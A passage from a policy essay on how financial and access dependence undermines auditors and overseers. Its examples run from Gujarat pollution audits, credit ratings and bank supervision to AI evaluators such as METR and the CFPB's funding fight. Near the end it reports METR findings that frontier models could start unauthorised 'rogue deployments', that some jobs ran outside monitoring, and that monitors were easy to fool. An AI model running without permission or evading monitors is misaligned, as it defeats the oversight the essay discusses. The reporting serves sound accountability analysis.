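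Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a pool still has a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency brings in more work. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

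There is weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy and rechecking their work each had a separate effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditing firms also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

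The researchers funded the central pool with money they had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a pooled levy, in which the factories would have paid for the auditors collectively. Gujarat came closer to one in 2015, when the regulator adopted random assignment across the state. Factories now pay a fixed price, and software picks the auditor, so neither factories nor officials can influence the choice. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since then.

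### Credit ratings when the borrower pays

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay, an arrangement called the issuer-pays model. A better grade lets the company borrow more cheaply, so it has a reason to prefer a generous agency. Investors used to pay the agencies by subscribing to their ratings.

The agencies began charging issuers at different times, which allows a comparison. Moody's was already charging issuers when Standard & Poor's (S&P) started in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but they rose to match Moody's after S&P began charging issuers.

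S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that created a stronger conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in larger fees or because they were of lower quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards generally, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too, so the fees are a likely cause. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

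Two other studies, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, also point to money as a cause. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's commercial side.

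### Investors have interests too

If payment by issuers causes bias, charging investors again might seem to solve the problem. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charges investors and claims that its model is free of conflicts of interest, according to Lee et al. (2021), who also list three studies that favour investor-paid ratings.

More recent evidence is less favourable. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades. How an agency works may therefore matter as much as who pays it.

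Investors can also want a particular rating, since they gain from a higher one if they own the bond and from a lower one if they have bet against it. Egan-Jones claimed to be unaware of which positions its clients held, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the agency because this was untrue.

*Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment on whether such knowledge affects ratings. The researchers used graduate business students in place of professional analysts, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) explains. They gave the students the output of a rating model and varied whether an important client stood to gain from a good rating or a bad one. The students tended to favour the client, but less when the rated company had sophisticated investors likely to scrutinise the rating. Professionals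 might behave differently, since they have careers to protect and more practice at resisting pressure.

Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found a similar problem in Egan-Jones's real ratings. The agency tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Some investors want the high returns of risky bonds but must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating saves them money. If insurers or a developer's rivals paid for AI audits, they too might prefer a particular result.

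### When reputation keeps auditors honest

An auditor with a reputation for leniency may attract clients, but its approval is worth little if nobody believes it. Issuers pay for credit ratings because investors take them seriously, so an agency that inflates too many ratings could lose its business. Defenders of the issuer-pays model add that issuers give agencies private information, which should make the ratings more accurate.

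Reputation seems to work better when outsiders can compare an auditor's work with someone else's. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014) summarises a study which found that S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, a rival rating agency, began its coverage. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes. Competition improved S&P's ratings even though issuers still paid for them.

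Regulation may have a similar effect. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* concludes that issuer-paid agencies improved the quality and speed of their ratings when tighter rules threatened their market power. Share prices still fell more after downgrades by investor-paid agencies, which suggests investors continued to find them more informative.

Gujarat's pollution auditors had much less to gain from a good reputation under the old rules. The regulator considered the reports so inaccurate that it reviewed them mainly as a formality. Honest auditors therefore got little credit, and factories had little reason to pay extra for an honest audit.

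### Supervisors that live on fees

Public supervisors can also depend on the companies they oversee for money. American banks can choose to operate under a national or a state charter (licence). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and gets almost its entire budget from their fees. State banks are supervised by a state banking department, which usually charges fees, and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which do not. A bank that switches charters therefore takes its fees to a different supervisor.

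Rezende (2014) examined whether banks that switch charters get better treatment in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*. Supervisors grade each bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). The study covered examinations of small and medium-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks graded 3, about two-thirds of those that switched charters got a better grade at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that kept theirs.

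Part of this difference could arise because supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so those that switch may be healthier. To account for this, Rezende used the fees each bank would pay under either charter based on its size alone, which give some banks a reason to switch unrelated to their health. Rezende still found that switching in either direction greatly improved a bank's chance of a good grade. Banks that had switched were also more likely to fail than other banks with the same grade, which suggests their new supervisors had been too generous.

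Colonial Bank switched from a national charter to a state one in 2008, while the OCC was trying to lower the bank's grade, and failed the next year. Generous grades can also be unintentional. Vineyard Bank kept a good grade when it moved to the OCC in 2006, and an OCC official later said the agency had not known about steps the bank's previous supervisors had taken to deal with its problems.

Rezende's results fit with supervisors competing for banks and their fees, but don't show that the fees are the motive. A supervisor may also want more banks for the influence they bring, or may take time to understand a bank that is new to it.

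*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how federal and state supervisors graded the same banks. By law, the supervisors took turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks didn't choose who examined them each time. Federal supervisors lowered these banks' grades almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

We would expect this too if fees made supervisors lenient, since the states generally charge fees and the federal agencies that share this work do not. But Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* attributes the states' leniency to concern for local economies and to differences in resources, rather than to corruption. A state official who fears that strict supervision will reduce lending to local businesses would have the same fear if taxpayers covered the whole budget.

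### Drug companies and the FDA

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. Congress introduced the fees because reviews were slow and the agency had too few staff. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines for most reviews. Fees now pay for more than half of its work on new medicines, and approvals have become much faster.

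The FDA is less exposed to pressure than a bank supervisor in one respect, because a drug company cannot take its application to a rival American agency. The company also pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. But the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so drug companies have some influence over what the agency does with the money.

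Researchers disagree about whether the faster reviews have made medicines less safe. Deadlines can lead reviewers to miss a danger even if nobody wants to please a company, but delay can harm patients who need a new treatment. The fees have paid for capacity that taxpayers had not funded, and they come with conditions that affect how the agency uses it.

### Bias audits in New York City

The most direct evidence on audits of algorithms comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

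The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex or race by dividing the tool's selection rate for that group by its highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. A ratio far below 1 may indicate bias.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have great freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It cites Groves and colleagues, who found that only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. The low number may mean that many employers decided the law did not apply to them or that few used such tools, but nobody can tell which without knowing how many employers should have published an audit.

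The law's tests also have weaknesses. When a tool scores candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

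The rules also don't specify whether an audit must cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified further problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups that audits cover. Both work for a company that sells software for complying with the law, and Filippi and colleagues also work for an AI auditing company, so they may benefit from demand for more elaborate audits. The example of the ten interviews is valid whether or not they benefit.

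None of these studies compares auditors paid by employers with auditors paid by someone else, so they can't show whether the source of payment changes the results. They do show that an honest auditor can apply the required test correctly and still miss serious bias.

### How much applies to AI developers?

Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so an auditor that relies on their fees has more to lose from offending one of them. Losing one of twenty equal-sized clients costs an auditor 5 per cent of its income, while losing one of two costs it half. A pooled levy would weaken this pressure on auditors, but a fund with few contributors could itself run short of money if one refused to pay or successfully lobbied for a lower charge.

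Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Forty-two auditing firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of them already work for developers. If only three auditors are qualified to examine a company and two have conflicts of interest, the assignment cannot be random.

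Rechecking AI audits would be even harder. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chemicals in the same place with the same equipment, so a large difference was good evidence that the first report was wrong. Two honest AI evaluators may disagree because they chose different tests or interpreted a model's behaviour differently. Paying them according to how closely they agreed might encourage both to use safe, familiar methods.

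A second team could still repeat the tests that an evaluator says it ran and check whether the records support its conclusions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. An AI version could give evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden fault. This would measure how well they find known kinds of fault, but not whether they would recognise a new kind.

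The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it had recently used such penalties. More honest audits reduced pollution because a bad result could lead to these penalties. An AI evaluator that can only publish its findings might report just as honestly but have less effect on what a developer does.

METR and Transluce accept no fees for their current work inside AI companies, but the companies still choose whom to let in. The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing or paying their auditors, so its success is not evidence that refusing a fee is enough.

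## What does dependence cost in credibility?

An overseer that depends on others for money or access may soften or withhold findings to keep it, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did under the old rules. Even if it reports honestly, it may not be believed. Readers mainly doubt reassuring findings, and they doubt honest overseers as well as compromised ones because they cannot see whether anything has been left out.

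### How withheld findings devalue a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how large this loss can be. Suppose that 600 of 2,000 AI systems are unsafe, and that an independent auditor passes 95 per cent of the safe systems and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. A pass from this auditor lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent.

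Now suppose that the auditor depends on the developers and turns half of its adverse findings into passes.

| | Independent auditor | Auditor that suppresses half of its adverse findings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems passed | 1,330 | 1,365 |
| Unsafe systems passed | 60 | 330 |
| **Chance that a passed system is unsafe** | **4%** | **19%** |
| Safe systems failed | 70 | 35 |
| Unsafe systems failed | 540 | 270 |
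| **Chance that a failed system is unsafe** | **89%** | **89%** |

A pass from the dependent auditor is worth much less, but an adverse finding is worth as much as before. Bayes' rule explains the difference most simply in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding if the system is unsafe ÷ chance of the finding if it is safe)

The independent auditor fails 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 5 per cent of safe ones, so an adverse finding multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 18. Suppressing half of these findings lowers the percentages to 45 and 2.5, but the ratio is still 18. The suppressed findings become passes, so the chance that an unsafe system passes rises from 10 to 55 per cent, while the chance that a safe system passes rises only from 95 to 97.5 per cent.

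This result assumes that the auditor suppresses correct and mistaken findings at the same rate. An auditor might instead suppress the best-supported findings, because they would harm the developer most. If it suppressed 60 per cent of its correct adverse findings and none of its mistaken ones, a system that it failed would have a 76 per cent chance of being unsafe, rather than 89 per cent.

### Readers who do not know how much is missing

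Readers rarely know how much an auditor suppresses. If *s* is the share of adverse findings that become passes, the risk that remains after a pass is:

(0.03 + 0.27*s*) ÷ (0.695 + 0.305*s*)

The risk is 4 per cent with no suppression and 30 per cent with total suppression. The second figure is the same as before the audit, so in that case the pass is worthless. A reader who is unsure about *s* can use its average. For example, a reader who thinks the auditor is equally likely to suppress none or half of its adverse findings would use 25 per cent, which gives a risk of about 13 per cent.

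Suppose a hospital will use an AI system only if the risk is below 10 per cent. If the auditor is honest, a system that passes the audit has a 4 per cent risk, and the hospital should use it. But the hospital doubts the auditor, so it estimates the risk at 13 per cent and refuses. Its patients go without a useful system, and the developer gains nothing from having built a safe one. Developers with safe products therefore have a reason to want auditors whom outsiders trust, even if those auditors are less convenient.

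Suppression does less damage if it leaves a visible gap. If the auditor announces every audit in advance and suppressed findings go unpublished instead of being reported as passes, each published pass again means a risk of 4 per cent, and a missing result becomes a warning. This is why the right to disclose refusals and redactions, which several evaluators have negotiated with AI companies, is valuable even when the evaluators cannot disclose the information itself. In practice, reports also go missing because of delays or genuine secrets, so a missing result is a weaker warning than in the example.

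### What surveys show about trust in courts

Likewise, if people think that judges fear Congress, a ruling that upholds a law gives them little reason to believe the law is constitutional, though a ruling against the government is more convincing.

Gallup's *Americans Pass Judgment on Their Courts* (2024) found that 35 per cent of Americans had confidence in their judicial system, down from 59 per cent in 2020, one of the steepest falls Gallup had measured in any country. The median for wealthy countries was 55 per cent.

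Dependence on Congress is an unlikely cause, since judges' tenure and Congress's control of their budget were the same in both years. Public approval of the Supreme Court depends heavily on party. In July 2025 Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans approved of the Court, with approval at 75 per cent among Republicans and 11 per cent among Democrats. In a 2024 AP-NORC poll, seven in ten Americans thought the justices were guided more by their own ideology than by neutrality. Most of these critics seem to suspect the justices' own politics rather than pressure from Congress.

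The European Commission asks about outside pressure more directly in its surveys of perceived judicial independence. In 2023 about half of respondents across the European Union rated the independence of their country's courts as good. About four in five or more did so in Finland and Denmark, and fewer than three in ten in Poland and Croatia. People who gave a poor rating most often blamed interference or pressure from governments and politicians.

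Poles had good reason to distrust their courts. The government in office from 2015 to 2023 changed how judges were appointed and disciplined, and European courts ruled that several of the changes violated judicial independence. Distrust in Croatia is harder to explain, because the constitution gives the power to appoint judges to a council made up mostly of judges, so written protection evidently does not guarantee public trust. The survey questions cover the courts as a whole, so the results cannot separate worries about individual judges from worries about who controls the courts' money.

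### Democratic and legal legitimacy

Ferejohn and Kramer distinguish two kinds of legitimacy that courts need. A court has democratic legitimacy if people accept its power as compatible with elected government, which is hard for them to do if judges overrule lawmakers too freely. It has legal legitimacy if people believe that its decisions follow from the law, regardless of what the judges want or fear.

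When a court leaves a popular law alone, it can strengthen its democratic legitimacy while weakening its legal legitimacy. It avoids a confrontation with voters, but people who think it acted out of fear have less reason to accept its legal explanation. Doctrines such as standing reduce this conflict because they give judges a legal ground for staying out of a political dispute.

The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on President Barack Obama's health insurance law was a good test of whether restraint protects the Court's reputation. Chief Justice Roberts, a Republican appointee, joined four Democratic appointees in deferring to Congress and upholding most of the law, the most disputed of the period. Gallup found that 46 per cent of Americans approved of the Court afterwards, the same as the year before. Approval had risen from 46 to 68 per cent among Democrats but fallen from 50 to 29 per cent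 among Republicans.

Days after the ruling, CBS News reported that Roberts had planned to strike down the law's central requirement but changed sides under public pressure. In *Chief Justice Roberts's Health Care Decision Disrobed*, Christenson and Glick (2015) surveyed the same people before and after the ruling, and compared those who happened to come across this story with similar people who did not. People who learned of it came to see the Court as less legitimate. Whether or not the story was right about Roberts, suspicion of a political motive hurt the Court's credibility even though the ruling was restrained.

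The Court can also lose support by declining to act. On 1 September 2021 it cited difficult procedural questions in refusing to block a Texas law that banned most abortions. Gallup found that approval of the Court fell from 49 per cent in July to 40 per cent in September. Other controversial rulings that summer may have contributed to the fall, but the refusal did not protect the Court from criticism.

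These cases give little evidence that restraint protects a court's standing with the public. Restraint may still protect the court from Congress, which is Ferejohn and Kramer's main concern.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators of AI companies came under similar suspicion in September 2026, when Amodei and other company leaders proposed bringing them inside the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

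The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, responded to the companies' proposals with an open letter that more than 100 people signed. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as several people who work for evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

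1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should remove information from their reports only to protect a few critical interests, within a time limit.
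4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they can expect to keep after making one.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The ban on payments that depend on findings would do little by itself, because factories in Gujarat could influence auditors by choosing whom to hire. The protection against retaliation is more important, but the letter does not specify who should provide the lasting funds.

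Current agreements do not meet all five conditions. Accenture is a large customer of Anthropic, so it would struggle to show that it has no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's redaction rights over METR's November assessment were also much broader than the letter would allow.

The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it. The letter calls for conditions like these to be standardised and enforced, but evaluators currently adopt AEF-1 voluntarily.

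### Gaps in AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critiques of the Forum, argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) compares it with the conflict-of-interest rules of scientific journals. AEF-1's checklist has a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor, but none about people who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it, or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

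Bak-Coleman gives examples from real evaluations. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered OpenAI, and its checklist did not mention that one contributor had recently worked there.

Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own disclosure. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts, so the standard can cover a conflict that its checklist doesn't mention. But that rule lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, and a checklist is useful partly because it removes that choice. Adding a question about the previous four years to the checklist would be easy.

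AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from doing the work. A rival's stake would cast doubt especially on an evaluator's adverse findings.

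Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that an evaluator may soften a report because it hopes to be invited back. Disclosure cannot solve this, because the evaluator may have no shares, fees or relatives to disclose. The developer controls future access, and no rule that binds only evaluators can change that.

### Friends, spouses and colleagues

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can send METR's staff away. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that such a small group could even record what Anthropic is doing.

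Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to METR's page *Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser, is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage. He now works at Anthropic. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

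A similar problem arose at OpenAI. A lead outside investigator of the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation, but a sceptic could still ask whether the couple had discussed the appointment before the investigation ended.

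Company employees and safety researchers told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are right, and excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at an AI company would remove many of the people who understand the systems best. That is a reason to accept some conflicts of interest, but it does not make conflicted evaluators' findings more believable to outsiders.

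In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had never meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Amodei, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges replies that METR should have publicly corrected the comparison.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

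The critics also charge that people who fund evaluators own stakes in the companies being evaluated. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

The best-documented example involves Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Gyges points out that the two donors have invested in Anthropic, and that Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR has also received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving financed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant this money for METR, but admits having no proof.

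METR has other donors with connections to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as other investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. The critics are therefore right that some of METR's money comes from people who have invested in Anthropic, though these investors may since have sold their shares or given them away.

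METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. Barnes, who leads METR, previously wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The newer rule bars such gifts, but it applies to employees rather than investors.

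A donor who owns shares in an AI developer threatens an evaluator's independence less than a developer who pays the evaluator a fee. The donor could distort a finding only if they cared more about the share price than about the purpose of the gift, and if the evaluator knew this and could not manage without the money. METR has many donors, including the UK AI Security Institute and foundations with no obvious stake in AI. None of the critics has identified a finding that a donor changed.

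But the connection can harm an evaluator's credibility even if critics can't prove interference. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies' shareholders funding the organisations that check those companies. Most people would want to know about the shares even if the checkers were honest. Evaluators could at least ask their large donors to disclose any substantial holdings in the companies being assessed, and publish the answers.

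The complaint about effective altruism implies the opposite bias. Evaluators who fear AI too much will raise false alarms, so readers should doubt their adverse findings rather than their passes. In the earlier example, suppose the auditor suppresses nothing but turns a tenth of its passes into adverse findings. A failed system's chance of being unsafe drops from 89 to 73 per cent, while a passed system's stays at 4 per cent. Someone who believes that evaluators are both beholden to the companies and eager to frighten the public has reason to doubt both their passes and their adverse findings.

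### What adverse findings prove

METR's strongest defence is its record. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, concluded that AI models at all four companies it studied had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without permission in pursuit of its own goals. David Rein of METR, who tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company, found that models there had very broad permissions, that some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring system, and that the monitors were easy to fool. The report also found that the models were then too bad at parts of the task to do serious damage.

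METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review contradicted Anthropic by finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement appeared in the review even though Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it.

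A record like this should make readers more confident. Suppose a reader initially thinks an auditor is equally likely to be honest or to suppress half of its adverse findings. An honest auditor publishes adverse findings twice as often, so the reader should think the auditor 67 per cent likely to be honest after one such finding, and 89 per cent after three on separate systems. After ten passes in a row, the figure would be only 12 per cent. But if nearly all the systems really were safe, a long run of passes would be no cause for suspicion.

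METR's record is less conclusive than this calculation suggests. A cautious evaluator could publish criticisms that a developer can tolerate and hold back the one that would delay a product or frighten investors. Its criticisms can also come with a reassuring conclusion, as they did in both of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's own internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Readers can give the criticisms nearly full weight, but they should discount "the risk was low", which is a kind of pass, according to how much they think the review left out.

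Evaluators can reduce that discount by publishing evidence that others can check, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Until such methods exist, even a perfectly independent evaluator's opinion is not enough.

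METR's November assessment shows how hard this is. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Outsiders could have helped settle the question if they had seen the evidence, but Anthropic's competitors would have seen it too.

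## Can an oversight body's budget be protected from those it may offend?

A law can protect a body's income from the yearly budget vote, and American courts have enforced such a law even against the official in charge of the body. The protection is incomplete because whoever chooses the body's head can choose someone who does not want the money. Since 2025, the White House has pressured several oversight bodies, mainly by dismissing or replacing their leaders. In the private sector, Meta gave its own oversight body a secure income but kept control over what that body may examine.

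### A bureau funded by the central bank

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to supervise mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its supporters expected lenders to lobby against it, so they kept it out of the yearly appropriations. The bureau's director instead asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for money every quarter, up to a yearly cap (Congressional Research Service, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*, 2026). The cap began at 10 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses in fiscal year 2011 and reached 12 per cent in 2013. It then rose with labour costs, from $598 million in 2013 to $823 million in 2025, according to the report's 2025 version.

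Payday lenders, who make small, expensive, short-term loans, challenged the arrangement in court. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and the lenders argued that a standing permission to draw money was not an appropriation. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and authorise spending it for stated purposes. Congress may therefore fund a body indefinitely.

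Congress may also later reduce funding it had protected. The tax and spending act of July 2025 lowered the cap on the CFPB's funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Fed's 2009 expenses, a cut of 46 per cent, according to Public Citizen's *Congressional analysis details CFPB's dire financial state*. A cut of that size reduces the 2025 cap to about $446 million. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee had wanted to set the cap at zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this could not be included in a budget bill that could pass by a simple majority.

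Even so, the bureau was better protected than a body with a yearly appropriation. Congress can leave such a body short of money by failing to agree on a budget, as it did with the courts' defence lawyers in 2025. To cut the CFPB's money, a majority had to pass a law and get the president to sign it.

### A director who would not ask

The CFPB's supporters had planned for a hostile Congress, but the most serious threat came from the executive branch. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director in February 2025. He ordered staff to stop most work and told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the coming quarter. The administration also tried to fire nearly two-thirds of the staff, but a federal appeals court blocked the firings in June 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*.

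The bureau funded itself from savings for most of 2025. As they ran low, the Justice Department (2025) gave Vought a legal reason to let them run out. The law allows the bureau to draw on the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department advised means profits. OPB's *Oregon and 20 more Democratic-led states sue White House* (2025) explains that the Fed had been losing money since 2022, because the bonds it bought during the pandemic paid little interest while it paid banks much higher rates on their deposits. On the department's reading, the director should report the shortage to Congress and the president and wait for an ordinary appropriation.

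Reading "combined earnings" as profits has some basis, since investors often use "earnings" that way. But the Fed had kept paying the CFPB through years of losses, and it is hard to see why a Congress that wanted the bureau to have a steady income would have made that income depend on interest rates. Farrell and Mustafa's *State of New York v. Vought* (2026) describes the rival reading, in which combined earnings are the Fed's gross revenue, before expenses.

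Three federal judges ruled against the administration within nine months:

- In Washington on 30 December 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the new reading an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Fortune (2025) reported. The bureau's employees had brought the case.
- In California in March 2026, Judge Edward Davila ordered Vought to request money. According to Courthouse News, Davila wrote that the refusal frustrated Congress's intention to protect the bureau's funding from partisanship.
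- In Oregon in September 2026, a third judge held that the refusal was unlawful and violated the separation of powers. The order binds Mark Paoletta, who had by then replaced Vought, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), a press release from one of the winning parties.

Vought had complied after the first ruling. On 9 January 2026 he told Jackson that he had requested $145 million for the first three months of the year, although he disagreed with her, and the bureau did not appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). By September, Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* described the refusal to request funds as a suspended policy that had almost closed the bureau.

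The courts therefore enforced the funding law, but only after employees, charities and states had sued and the bureau had lost most of a year. The law lets the director decide how much money is reasonably necessary, so a judge would have to overrule that decision to order more than a director requested, even if the request were only a third of the maximum. A judge also cannot easily make a reluctant director open investigations. Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers* reports that in July 2026 Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not exist in its current form and urged Congress to restrict its money and powers further.

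### How the president gained control of the bureau

The 2010 law tried to prevent a president from installing a hostile director by giving the director a five-year term and removal protection, which meant the president could dismiss the director only for stated causes, such as misconduct. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it left great power with a single person whom the president could not freely dismiss, but the funding arrangement remained in place. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, who had more than a year left in his term, and Vought soon took over.

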